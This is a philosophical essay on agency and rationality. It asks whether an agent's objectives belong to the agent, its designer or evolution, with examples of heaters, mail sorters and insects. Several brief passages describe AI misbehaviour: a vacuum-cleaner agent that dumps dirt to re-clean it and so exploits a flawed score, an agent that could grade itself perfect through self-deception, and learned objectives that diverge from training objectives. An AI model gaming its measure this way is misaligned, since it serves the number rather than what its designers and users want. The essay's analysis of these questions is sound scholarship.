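# Whose objectives define an agent's intelligence: the agent's, its designer's or evolution's

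## The definition and what it leaves open

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the word *agent* for anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot, a company or a thermostat. The word does not imply that the agent acts on somebody else's behalf. The field also has a widely accepted definition of intelligence. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, states it in *If We Succeed* (2022), a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions "can be expected to achieve ...". He told Martin Ford in the interview *Stuart J. Russell* that the same definition covers humans.

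Part of the definition's appeal is that an entity needs no brain, language or inner life to qualify, so the same standard applies to a chess program and a crow. But the definition leaves three things open. The first is whether "its" objectives are ones the entity has, as a person has a wish, or only ones it serves, as a bridge serves a purpose. The second is whose probabilities "expected" refers to, which might be those of the entity, its maker or an onlooker. The third is who chooses the action, since an action usually involves a choice among options that the entity may make at the time or someone else may have made years before.

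We therefore need to specify whether the objective, the expectation and the choice each belong to the agent itself, to the designer who picked it out of the many possible agents, or, for humans and other animals, to evolution by natural selection. The answer may differ for each of them.

Other definitions also don't say whose goals count, or they choose an owner without comment. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gathers about seventy definitions, in which success with respect to some goal or objective is a recurring feature. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defines intelligence as skill in getting whatever you want out of your life, so the objective is the person's own. Howard Gardner, also a psychologist, speaks of solving problems and making products that a culture values, so the standard comes from the person's culture. Allen Newell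 and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, wrote of behaviour appropriate to "the ends of the system" without saying where those ends come from. Legg and Hutter themselves summarise intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without specifying whose goals, and they also turned this summary into a mathematical measure.

### From Aristotle to expected utility

The definition was originally one for people, and in people the gap is hard to see because the same person has the desire, does the reasoning and makes the choice. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade; each takes the end as given and looks for the best way to achieve it. The inquiry stops when it reaches "the commanding part of ourselves", because that part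 does the choosing, and Aristotle defines choice as deliberate desire for something in our power. But he compares the commanding part to Homer's kings, who announced to the people what they had chosen, and in that comparison one party makes the choice and another carries it out.

Antoine Arnauld, a French theologian, brought in uncertainty in the seventeenth century. On Russell's account he proposed that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome: list what an action might lead to, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and add up. Writing U for value, the quantity for an action *a* is

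EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome, given *a*) × U(outcome)

and the right action is the one for which this sum is largest. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli changed what U stands for. Until then it had typically been money. Bernoulli made it an internal quantity, *utility*, so that the loss of a hundred coins can weigh more with a poor man than with a rich one. The sum is then called expected utility. The change matters for the question of location, since an internal quantity has to be internal to someone.

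The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944. They set out conditions on preferences, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), and proved that one can describe any agent that meets them as maximising expected utility. The agent need not hold a utility function or calculate expected utility for this description to apply. Unlike Aristotle's doctor, who wants, reckons and chooses, their agent need only show a consistent pattern of preferences, whether that pattern came from thought, habit or an engineer's design.

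AI researchers of the 1940s and 1950s adopted this definition of intelligence as the basis for their work. Russell now thinks it was a mistake to apply the human definition to machines unchanged. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that machines should pursue human objectives instead of their own.

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (2023), Ava Thomas Wright and Jacob Sparks object that the whole tradition covers only means. They argue that a machine that takes sophisticated means to pointless ends is not really intelligent, even if humans wanted those ends. If they are right, the standard for ends doesn't come from the agent, its designer or evolution, because whether a reason is good doesn't depend on who wants the result. The expectation and the choice would still have to be located somewhere, however, since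 something has to weigh the reasons and act on them.

### What an agent does and what runs inside it

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Russell and Peter Norvig distinguish an agent's behaviour from the machinery that produces it. The *agent function* is the complete table that pairs every possible history of perceptions with what the agent would do next. The *agent program* runs on actual hardware and produces that behaviour. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. Its function is an infinite table, because its history of perceptions can be any length, but its program takes three lines: if the square is dirty, suck; if it is clean and is A, go right; if it is clean and is B, go left. Quite different programs can share one function, so somebody who watches only the behaviour cannot tell them apart.

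Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that selects, for each possible history of perceptions, the action with the highest expected score, given that history and its built-in knowledge. The score comes from a *performance measure*, which a designer devises and applies to what happens in the environment. Whether the vacuum cleaner in their example is rational therefore depends on the measure. If it earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and if the layout is known and clean squares stay clean, no agent can expect to do better. If it also loses a point for every move, the same machine does badly, because it keeps moving between two clean squares. Russell and Norvig score the environment rather than the agent's opinion of its own performance because an agent that graded itself could get a perfect score by deceiving itself.

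The vacuum cleaner contains no score or probabilities, but Russell and Norvig still call it rational, while noting that it "has no idea what its utility function is". They also describe a utility-based agent, whose program contains a utility function, an internal copy of the external measure, and compares options by expected utility as it runs. Both agents count as rational if they score well on the external measure. Russell and Norvig are therefore fairly definite that the objective starts with the designer, but they don't require the agent itself to choose by comparing expected utilities.

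A designer cannot always specify in advance what an agent should do in every situation. A lookup table for chess would need at least 10^150 entries, and the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. A chess machine must therefore use a compact procedure, so it is debatable whether running that procedure amounts to choosing.

### A heater in a greenhouse

Suppose a greenhouse heater costs 20 to run for a night, and the grower loses a crop worth 100 if frost comes while the heater is off. The chance of frost tonight is 0.3. Leaving the heater off loses 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, so running it is better by 10.

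In one version, an engineer does this sum once and installs a fixed heater with a single rule, "heat every night". In the other, the engineer installs a forecasting heater, which receives the chance of frost each evening, multiplies it by 100, and switches on if the result is more than 20. Both heaters switch on when the chance of frost is 0.3. When the chance is 0.1, not heating would lose only 10 on average, so the forecasting heater stays off, while the fixed heater burns 20 to prevent that loss.

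Suppose the grower brings in a new crop every day, so 100 is at stake each night, and an unheated crop has a 0.3 chance of being lost on two nights in three and a 0.1 chance on the third. Over three nights, the fixed heater costs 60, and the forecasting heater costs 20 + 20 + 10 = 50 on average. Never heating would cost 70 on average, so the engineer's rule was the best of those that ignore the forecast. If the forecasts cost more than 10 for the three nights, the grower should buy the fixed heater.

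The objective doesn't determine which device is intelligent, because in both cases it came from the grower, who wants to sell the crop and save fuel. The forecasting heater stores the numbers 100 and 20, but it loses nothing if the crop freezes. The devices differ in the expectation and the choice. For the fixed heater, the engineer worked from a probability, compared two options and dropped one, which left the device nothing to compare. The forecasting heater compares options on the night itself, though by a method the engineer picked in advance.

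David Poole and Alan Mackworth write in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) that an agent is "judged solely by how it acts", and that agents with the same effect in the world are equally good. By that rule, the forecasting heater is better because of how it acts on mild nights. This seems right as far as it goes, but a third device raises a difficulty. The engineer notices that 100 times the chance of frost exceeds 20 exactly when the chance exceeds 0.2, and installs a switch that turns the heater on above 0.2. This threshold heater acts like the forecasting heater at every possible forecast. The two share an agent function, although only the forecasting heater contains costs and compares them. They act differently only if something else changes. If the price of a night's fuel doubles to 40 and someone enters the new price into the forecasting heater, it will stay off at a 0.3 chance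 of frost, while the threshold heater, which can't take a price, will switch on. A defender of the rule can reply that the price is one more thing to perceive, so the two agent functions were never quite the same. But someone who thinks the forecasting heater is more intelligent even in a world where fuel always costs 20 must be relying on what goes on inside it.

We can also ask what the device's internal states are about. Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. A belief can be about frost and a goal can be about a crop, but a pebble is not about anything. The 0.3 in the forecasting heater seems to be about frost only because an engineer connected it to a forecast and people read it that way. Intentionality is *derived* if it comes from someone else's purposes, like that of a road sign, and *original* if it does not. Human thought is the usual example of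 original intentionality, though philosophers dispute even that. In the section *Agents* of an earlier edition of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth describe a thermostat as having preferences embedded in it, such as a pleasant room, which it arguably does not know are its preferences. They add that an agent's preferences are often its designer's, and that treating something as having preferences at all is a modelling assumption that may or may not suit the case.

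The engineer could also train the device instead of writing its rule. In *reinforcement learning*, a learning procedure changes an agent's program in response to *reward*, a number that scores how things have gone. A trained heater might begin by switching on at random, receive −20 for every night of heating and −100 for every lost crop, and over many nights move towards whichever rule had lost the fewest points. A neural network is a program made of many adjustable numbers, which a learning procedure tunes to improve a score called the *training objective*. Russell and Norvig insist that the standard behind such feedback stay fixed and outside the agent, so that the agent cannot change it to fit its own behaviour. They suggest that pain and hunger act as hard-wired standards of this kind in animals.

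The expectation is harder to locate in this heater than in the other two. The engineer set the reward, but nobody had to know that the chance of frost was 0.3, because the crops that froze during training took the place of a calculated average. The device may also have learned a rule that would surprise the engineer, such as "heat in January" if every cold night during training fell in January. Similarly, a trained network's training objective may differ from its *learned objective*, which is what the network actually pursues, if it pursues anything.

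### An animal in the cold

A hypothetical lizard digs itself into the soil at dusk every autumn evening. Digging uses energy that could have gone into eggs, but a frost kills any lizard left on the surface. *Natural selection* can produce this habit without anyone calculating whether it is worthwhile. Lizards vary in how readily they dig, and young lizards tend to take after their parents. Where frosts are common, the diggers leave more young, so digging spreads. Selection sorts heritable traits by *fitness*, or expected reproductive success. If digging lowers fitness by 20 units and a frost lowers the fitness of a lizard on the surface by 100, then on the simplest calculation the habit spreads wherever the chance of frost is above 0.2, the same threshold the engineer calculated for the greenhouse.

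The lizard is invented, but Russell and Norvig give a real example of the same kind. A dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle continues to the nest and makes the motions of plugging it anyway. They write that evolution has built an assumption into the beetle's behaviour, which fails when that assumption is false. They say that an agent lacks *autonomy* to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions. In that respect, the beetle is much like the fixed heater on a mild night.

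The likeness is weaker when it comes to the objective. The heater has a grower behind it who wants the crop to live. The lizard and the beetle have no such person behind them, and it is debatable whether fitness is an objective at all or only a quantity that selection happens to increase. But the lizard, unlike the heaters, may feel the cold and want to get out of it. If so, the animal itself has an objective, whatever part selection played in putting it there.

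A person who lights a stove on a frosty evening has read the forecast, wants to be warm, and could have gone to bed instead. The knowledge, the goal and the choice all seem to be in the person, as they were in Aristotle's doctor. Yet natural selection helped produce the wish for warmth. Poole and Mackworth trace human intelligence to biology, culture and lifelong learning, so parents and teachers also helped shape the person beforehand.

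There are four main views on where to locate the objective, the expectation and the choice. The first is that the designer does the expecting and choosing, and that what is rational is the designer's selection of this agent over other possible agents, as Jonathan Tash argued in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* (1994). The second is that an entity can be intelligent only in pursuing its own objectives, so a heater is not intelligent even if it saves many crops. The third is that human objectives are derived too, because evolution designed us much as the engineer designed the heater. The fourth is that the location depends on the purpose of whoever is measuring or describing the agent, and that there is no fact about it apart from such a purpose.

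## The view that the designer does the choosing and expecting

Tash accepts expected utility as an account of which plan is best. A *plan* here is a tree of actions that specifies what to do now and what to do later, depending on what the agent finds out in the meantime. But he objects that hardly any agent could find the best plan in time. For example, someone playing speed chess against a program whose specifications she has studied has, in principle, all the information she needs to maximise her chance of winning, but she can't finish the enormous calculation before her time runs out.

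### From the best plan to the best agent

Herbert Simon responded in 1955 by requiring only that an agent *satisfice*, which means that it looks through some of the possible plans and takes one that is good enough even in the worst case. Tash objects that somebody has to decide what counts as good enough and which plans to look at, and that this decision isn't obviously easier than the original one.

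In 1991 Russell and Eric Wefald proposed looking for the best agent instead of the best action. A designer takes the hardware as given and picks the program that will do best on it. The designer then doesn't have to account separately for the time spent computing, because a program that computes for too long will do badly.

Tash concludes from this that the designer does the choosing. An agent regarded as a particular algorithm running on a particular machine does whatever the algorithm does, and "choice" is not necessarily a natural word for that. But the designer did choose this algorithm over others and could have chosen badly. The standards of rationality therefore apply to the designer's choice, and calling an agent rational describes a relation between it and a designer.

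On this view, the fixed heater and the forecasting heater in the greenhouse have the same status. The forecasting heater compares two costs every evening, but that comparison is just its program running. Whether it was a good heater to install depends on things the engineer has to weigh, such as the price of forecasts.

Tash himself raises the worry that the work has only moved to the designer. Picking the best speed-chess program for a given computer may be as hopeless as finding perfect play. The designer does have an advantage that Tash doesn't mention, which is that a program picked once may run a million times. A month's work on the program can therefore be worthwhile, even though a month's work on a single move would be absurd. But this only helps if a month is long enough to find the best program.

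### Betting on products

We might instead try to build the designer's role into the agent, as a *metalevel*. This is a part of the agent that decides which calculations the rest should carry out, much as the whole agent decides which actions to take. If this worked, the agent could ensure its own rationality without an outside designer.

Tash tests the idea on a case the philosopher Ian Hacking described in 1967. An agent has to bet on which of two products is larger, where each is the product of two five-digit binary numbers. It starts with rough odds and can do the multiplications, but they take effort. The metalevel has to decide whether that effort outweighs what the agent would expect to lose by guessing.

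Suppose the agent loses 10 if it bets wrong, and the rough odds give it a 0.7 chance of guessing right. Guessing then loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, so the agent should multiply if doing so loses it less than 3. It has to decide this at the metalevel without knowing the products, since finding them is the work it is trying to avoid. It also has to estimate the work and the expected loss and compare the two, and the calculation above leaves out what it loses by doing so. If these metalevel calculations lose it 4, the agent would have done better to guess straight away.

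Deciding whether the metalevel is worth running therefore takes a further level above it. Hacking recognised this, but thought that the calculations would get smaller at each level until one could ignore them. Tash doubts this because, in this example, the metalevel's procedure looks more complicated to specify than either multiplying or guessing. It is also only one of many possible metalevels, each of which leaves out a different part of what the agent could work out, and choosing among them is harder still. Each level is manageable only because either a yet more complicated level or a designer outside the agent has already settled what it may ignore.

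Tash concludes that neither an agent nor a designer can apply the standard of rationality to itself. This seems right if it means that no agent can check all of its own reasoning before relying on any of it. Metalevels can still be useful, and he allows that they may make an agent more flexible. Chess programs, for example, benefit from simple rules about how far ahead to look. But a programmer has to supply these rules, or at least the method for finding them.

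### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) made Russell and Wefald's proposal mathematically exact. The paper compares it with three older standards. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, but no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A calculatively rational agent eventually works out what would have been the best action when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10^50 times too long to choose its move. A metalevel rational agent finds the best series of calculations for each decision, which leads to the problem with Hacking's bet. Under the paper's own standard, *bounded optimality*, an agent behaves as well as its computing resources allow.

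To define it, let M be the machine and L the set of all programs that M can run, and let *l* be one of those programs. The designer doesn't know exactly what environment the agent will face, so let **E** be the set of environments it might face and p(E) the probability of each one. Finally, let U be a function that assigns a utility to any complete history of what happens in an environment. If M runs *l* in one environment E, a certain history results, and V(*l*, M, E) is the utility of that history. The value of the program over the whole set is the average, weighted by probability:

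V(*l*, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × V(*l*, M, E), summed over every E in **E**

A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

*l*_opt = argmax V(*l*, M, **E**), taken over every *l* in L

where "argmax" means whichever *l* makes the value largest.

The agent appears in these formulas only as *l* and M. Russell and Subramanian describe U as "external to the agent and its environment" and say that it defines the problem the designer has to solve. A program may contain a copy of U but doesn't have to. In the classical theory, as they note, an agent calculates expected utility from its own beliefs, whereas p(E) is the designer's distribution over environments. They take the maximum over programs because programs are what designers control.

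The main attraction of this standard is that some program always meets it. An ordinary computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2^26 bits, so it can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Most of them don't play chess at all, but at least one has the best expected score under tournament conditions. A program that searched to the end of the game for the perfect move would not be the best, because it would lose on time. Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't identify the best program.

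### A mail sorter

They can name it for a simpler machine, which reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The right bin scores 1, the wrong bin 0, and a bin for rejected letters something in between. The machine has to act before the next letter arrives, and the arrival time isn't known in advance. It has several reading procedures, each with a running time and a *quality*, here the probability that its answer is right. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the next letter is about to arrive, the machine acts on the answer from the highest-quality procedure it has finished.

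In their small example of such a machine, one procedure takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and the last takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If the machine runs all three in that order, it finishes the quickest at 2 seconds and the middle one at 7. It never finishes the slowest, which would take until 14. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, and between 7 and 10 with probability 0.3, so the program is worth

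0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The most accurate procedure run alone scores lower, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it usually misses the deadline. The middle procedure run alone also scores 0.25.

Russell and Subramanian then simulated a sorter that could use forty neural networks, of which the slower ones were more accurate. They compared the best list of networks with the best single network, and with two rules of thumb that picked a network by its chance of finishing in time. Both the best list and the best single network worked best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the list scored about 7 per cent more on the same hardware. A quick network at the start of the list gives the machine a result to act on if the next letter comes early, so it rejects fewer letters. The list's lead grew as the arrival times became more variable.

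The expecting and choosing happen before the sorter handles any letters. Someone has to supply the running times, the qualities and the distribution of arrival times, and then an algorithm builds the best list. The number of steps grows with n² × T, where n is the number of procedures and T is their total running time. For forty networks with running times of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, that is 1,600 × 820, or about 1.3 million, which is trivial for a computer. The burden that worried Tash is therefore slight here, and he allows for rare cases like this. The finished sorter works down its list and keeps the latest answer, with no information about how often letters arrive.

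When the machine learns, the designer no longer needs to know how good each procedure is, only that the learning method works. Russell and Subramanian consider a sorter that learns both its procedures and their qualities from practice letters. They prove that if each learned procedure falls short of the best one of its length by at most ε, and each estimate of quality is off by at most δ, the resulting program is worth at most ε + 2δ less than the best possible program. Russell and Norvig go further in *Intelligent Agents*, writing that experience can make a rational agent's behaviour effectively independent of its prior knowledge.

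According to Tash, a learning agent merely behaves in some way after each observation, and the designer judges whether that behavior is sensible. The designer judges it using a *prior*, the probabilities held before any evidence comes in, which already imply what to believe after every possible observation. This is a reasonable account of who judges the learning, but a less convincing one of who does the expecting, because the estimates are in the machine and the designer may never have looked at them.

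### Why the measure stays outside the agent

Russell and Norvig don't let an agent grade itself, and human behavior shows why. People who fail to get something, such as a Nobel Prize, are notorious for "sour grapes", or deciding they never really wanted it.

Russell and Norvig's argument for an external measure shows only that the agent mustn't be free to adjust the measure to suit its results, not that the measure must belong to someone else. A woman who wants to play the violin well has an objective of her own, but she can fail at it even if she believes she has succeeded, because it concerns her playing, not her opinion of it. So a measure can be external in the sense that matters to Russell and Norvig and still be the agent's own.

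Designers can also get the measure wrong. If a designer scores a vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it picks up in a shift, a rational machine will clean the floor, dump the dirt and clean it up again. Russell and Norvig therefore advise designers to score what they want in the environment, such as a clean floor, rather than how they think the agent should behave. So "the designer's objective" can mean either what the designer wants or the measure the designer wrote down. Bounded optimality applies to whatever the designer wrote down as U, even if it doesn't match what the designer wants.

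### Agents that the environment runs

The mail sorter receives letters from its environment, but the environment can't damage its program. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped this separation. In the framework of Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, the environment itself runs the agent's program, and it can alter or destroy it. Let π₁ be the agent's initial program and π₂, π₃ and so on what it has become at each later step. The value of a history up to step t − 1 is

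V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over every possible πₜ

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces πₜ after that history, u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The most intelligent agent is the π₁ with the highest value among all programs up to a certain length.

After π₁ is selected, this formula only averages over what the environment might do. Orseau and Ring conclude that "genuine choice" belongs only to the processes that determine the initial program, such as programmers. The expectation is also the designer's. Because nobody knows the true environment, they suggest that ρ should be a very general distribution, biased towards whatever humans know or think relevant. The limit on the program's length is the number of bits that the programmers are willing to use.

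The agent doesn't need to represent the objective either. Orseau and Ring imagine an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The utility is 1 while a certain pattern of cells, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders come in from outside and can destroy the heart. The best initial pattern might avoid the gliders in sophisticated ways even though nothing in it represents survival as a goal.

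However, they add that the programmers are part of the environment too, so the agent ultimately results from the environment's initial conditions. It is then hard to see why only the programmers could genuinely choose. If being computed by the environment doesn't prevent them from choosing, the agent might be able to choose as well, and if it does prevent choice, the programmers can't choose either. The formula does show that anyone who wants to optimise something must treat part of the world as open to choice and the rest as something to predict. Programmers deciding what to write will naturally treat π₁ as the open part, but this doesn't tell us whether the program makes choices once it is running.

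An agent that rewrites itself or builds a successor is also a designer, and Tash's doubts about self-assessment have a counterpart in logic for such an agent. Orseau and Ring avoid the issue by scoring every candidate program from outside. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014) presents a reply by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who consider an agent that has to reason about its own future versions. In their formal-logic model, some naive approaches lead the agent into faulty reasoning that lets it put off an important task forever.

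### Knowledge that the designer ascribes

A machine that expects nothing might still have knowledge, which would give it some claim to be more than its designer's instrument. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) presents a theory in which even this knowledge involves the designer. Its *situated automata* are machines whose internal states reliably match conditions in the world. In this theory, the symbols or numbers inside such a machine are significant only because they are "semantically meaningful to the designer" and because the designer has built the machine so that whatever a value stands for is true when the machine has that value.

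In one example, part of a machine's memory tracks the age of a man called Fred. The value [1, 14] means that Fred is at least 14, and a 0 in the first place means that the machine has no information. If another part of the machine has the value [1, 16], a rule combines the two by keeping the larger number. If people can vote at 18, then [1, 18] also carries the information that Fred can vote. The machine doesn't need to contain any sentence about Fred or voting. Kaelbling (1993) explains in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents* that the designer can specify an agent's knowledge and behaviour in symbols, which can then become a compact calculation for the agent to perform.

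Rosenschein and Kaelbling treat goals in a similar way. They hold that, for an agent with a single overall goal, having a lesser goal means having the information that achieving the lesser goal would achieve the overall one. This explains lesser goals in terms of information but takes the overall goal for granted.

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, give a general definition of this kind of knowledge. A component of a system knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible state of the system that is consistent with the component's current state. By this definition, when the threshold heater is on, it knows that the forecast chance of frost is above 0.2. Fagin and colleagues stress that such knowledge is external, meaning that the component can't answer questions from it but a designer can use it to reason about the system. Witzel and Zvesper (2008), in *Epistemic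 Logic and Explicit Knowledge in Distributed Programming*, likewise point out that the components never compute the knowledge that designers ascribe to them.

The ascription of knowledge to the machine is only partly the designer's, though. If everybody who built the machine died, it would still have the value [1, 14] only when Fred was at least 14, because that match is a fact about the machine and the world. The same value also matches countless other facts, such as that Fred is at least 13, and the designer picks out the useful one. The designer also decides which states of the world to treat as possible, and a mistake there would mean that the machine knows less than the designer thinks. The ascription can therefore be wrong, which would be odd if it depended only on the designer's say-so.

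### Who judges the designer

If an agent is rational only in relation to a designer, we can ask what makes the designer rational. Tash answers that somebody else has to treat the designer as an agent, look at the assumptions the designer made without deliberating, and compare the designer with the alternatives. That judge has assumptions too, which only a further outsider can assess, and Tash accepts this regress.

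The regress only rules out establishing that an agent is rational without assuming anything. Each judgment needs one judge and some assumptions, but nobody has to judge the judge first. A grower can judge an engineer's heater, for example, even if no accountant has judged the grower.

The drawback is that verdicts depend on who is judging. Suppose one engineer thinks the chance of frost is 0.3 every night and another thinks it is 0.1. The same fixed heater is then a rational choice for the first engineer and a waste of fuel for the second. Tash can say only that a third person might judge between them using their own prior. But if frost comes on three nights in ten, the second engineer seems to be wrong.

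In the definition of bounded optimality, p(E) can be how often each environment really occurs rather than anyone's opinion. Under that reading, one program is the best for the machine whether or not anyone has found it, just as there is a best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer, though nobody can name it. The designer's beliefs then explain why a program was installed, but they don't make it a good one. Somebody still has to supply U, and events that happen only once may have no frequencies. So the case for attributing the expectation to the designer is weaker than the case for attributing the objective to them, at least when the environment repeats itself.

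Tash calls agent and designer "interpretational roles", which we assign to make sense of a system's behaviour, and he concedes that a single machine can contain both. A metalevel can be the designer in relation to the part it controls, and it becomes an agent only when someone asks whether it is rational itself. He uses this to answer Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, two critics of AI research, who held that a computer merely expresses its designers' commitments. Tash agrees with them in the usual case, where a person has the designer's role and the machine is a means of keeping that person's promises. But if a metalevel has the role, we can reasonably describe it as committed to the rational behaviour of the part it controls. The forecasting heater doesn't have a separate metalevel, but a more elaborate heater might, and then some of the choosing would take place inside the machine.

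### Agents that nobody designed

Simon had no designer in mind when he introduced bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his aim of describing behaviour compatible with the information and computing power that "organisms, including man" actually have. Psychologists have since applied something very like bounded optimality to people. *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) treats human cognition as the best use of limited computational resources, and argues that this can reconcile our impressive abilities with our apparent irrationality. The brain replaces M and the mental procedures it can carry out replace L, but nobody chose the procedure a person uses.

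Tash's view can cover such cases because it lets the analyst take the designer's role. He notes that economists already model other people this way. An entomologist could do the same for the sphex wasp, which Russell and Norvig describe. The female drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check it, comes out and drags the caterpillar inside. If someone moves the caterpillar a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, and she will repeat this through dozens of interruptions. The entomologist can ask whether the wasp's nervous system could run another routine that would leave her with more provisioned burrows.

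But the entomologist compares routines without choosing one, and Tash brought in the designer because the designer's choice is the one that standards of rationality apply to. Nobody chose the wasp's routine, unless we count natural selection as choosing it, which is disputed. The entomologist only scores the wasp, using a measure and a set of alternatives that the entomologist picked.

The same point applies to accidents outside biology. Suppose the engineer's fixed heater contains an unconnected forecast receiver, and lightning fuses two wires so that the heater now behaves like the threshold heater. If the forecasts are free, the heater now costs the grower less, so it is better by the grower's own measure. This is true even though nobody selected the device and, if the grower never notices the change, nobody will have decided to keep it.

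We need a measure to say how well a device does, but we don't need a designer who picked the device. The designer matters when we want to know who deserves credit for the device being good. Nobody seems to deserve credit for the lightning-struck heater. People weren't designed either, but we usually do give them credit, and it isn't obvious how the view that the designer always does the choosing could explain this.

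## The view that the objectives must be the agent's own

One explanation is that people have objectives of their own and the heater doesn't. Someone who takes this view can agree that the engineer chose well and still deny that the heater is intelligent.

Holders of this view disagree about what makes an objective an agent's own. Some say it depends on what the agent's internal states mean, some on whether the agent keeps itself in existence, and others on whether it develops purposes that nobody gave it. Several also disagree with AI textbooks by denying that a thermostat is an agent. That disagreement is mostly about the word "agent", but whether a thermostat has goals is more than a question of wording.

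### Symbols that mean something to the machine

A goal has to be about something, so an entity whose states aren't about anything can't have one. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running a program is never enough to give a machine states that are about something. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back when others come in, going only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. If a story described a man who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, Searle would correctly answer, in Chinese, that the man didn't eat it, without knowing that the story had a hamburger in it. He does everything a computer would do in running the program,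 so he concludes that a computer wouldn't understand the story either.

Some AI researchers replied that Searle is one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, does understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. To maintain their reply, his critics must say that a man can contain a system that understands Chinese when he doesn't, which Searle finds absurd.

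Searle says we describe a thermostat as perceiving changes in temperature because "our tools are extensions of our purposes". He argues that any meaning in a computer is in the minds of the people who program and use it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who disagreed with Searle about much else, agreed that artefacts have only derived intentionality. On this view, a vending machine that accepts a worthless disc has made a mistake only by the standards of the people who use it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the contrast with humans, arguing that evolution designed us too.

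Searle doesn't think that being man-made rules out having goals. He says that an artificial machine could obviously think if its nervous system were sufficiently like ours, and that some other chemistry might work as well. In his view, a program isn't enough, and the machine must have the same causal powers as a brain. But he doesn't say what those powers are, beyond the power to produce intentionality, so it's hard to use his account to judge whether an unfamiliar machine has them.

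### Learning what a state is for

Fred Dretske agreed with Searle about existing computers, but thought that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning. He was trying to explain how an internal state can be wrong. A doorbell's ring indicates that someone is pressing the button as long as the circuit is sound. If a short circuit sets off the bell, the ring doesn't indicate that someone is pressing the button, so in this sense of "indicate" it can't be wrong. It can be wrong only if its job is to indicate a visitor and it sometimes fails. We gave the doorbell that job, but Dretske wanted to find jobs that don't depend on anybody's purposes, and he thought that learning creates them. As an organism meets many stimuli, one of its internal states can come to correlate with a particular kind of thing, and the state then acquires the job of indicating that thing for the organism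 itself.

The trained heater might qualify. If, over many nights of lost crops, one of its internal states came to switch on the burner because that state had coincided with frost, then by Dretske's criterion the state could mean frost to the heater. If an engineer had wired in the same state, it would mean frost only to the engineer. Dretske held that we could in principle make an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the moment of its creation.

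If the engineer copied the trained heater's settings into a second heater, the second would work in exactly the same way but would have learned nothing. On this view, only the trained heater's states would have meaning of their own. This consequence is awkward, though not absurd. A real banknote differs from a perfect forgery only in its history, but we don't usually think that having a goal depends on history in that way.

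Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between learning and later use. While a state is still acquiring its meaning, whatever triggers it helps to determine what it means, so it can't be wrong until its meaning is fixed. Suppose the heater also responds to clear but mild nights, and training ends after 200 nights. If it switches on during a clear, mild night 199, that response helps to make the state mean "frost or clear sky". On night 201, the same response to the same sky is an error. Fodor questioned whether anything marks the end of learning. An engineer can end a machine's learning by switching off the learning procedure, but then the designer is settling what the machine's states mean, which Dretske was trying to avoid. An animal that learns all its life has no such end point. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that the appeal to learning fails to allow for misrepresentation.

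Dretske might say that the line is merely vague, like the line between childhood and adulthood, but this reply helps him less because he wanted each state to have one definite meaning.

Fodor's other objection was that, under this criterion, nothing innate has meaning. Dretske accepted this and denied that there are or could be innate concepts or beliefs. He held that we appeal to an individual's reasons only to explain behaviour it has learned. So a belief that frost is coming isn't why a lizard digs itself in on its first autumn evening. That may be true of lizards, but Dretske's view also implies that a heater could have beliefs about frost before a lizard does.

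### Keeping oneself in existence

Learning from reward requires that some results count as better than others. The engineer arranged this for the trained heater by setting its reward. A hungry animal prefers food to no food without anyone having to set a reward for it.

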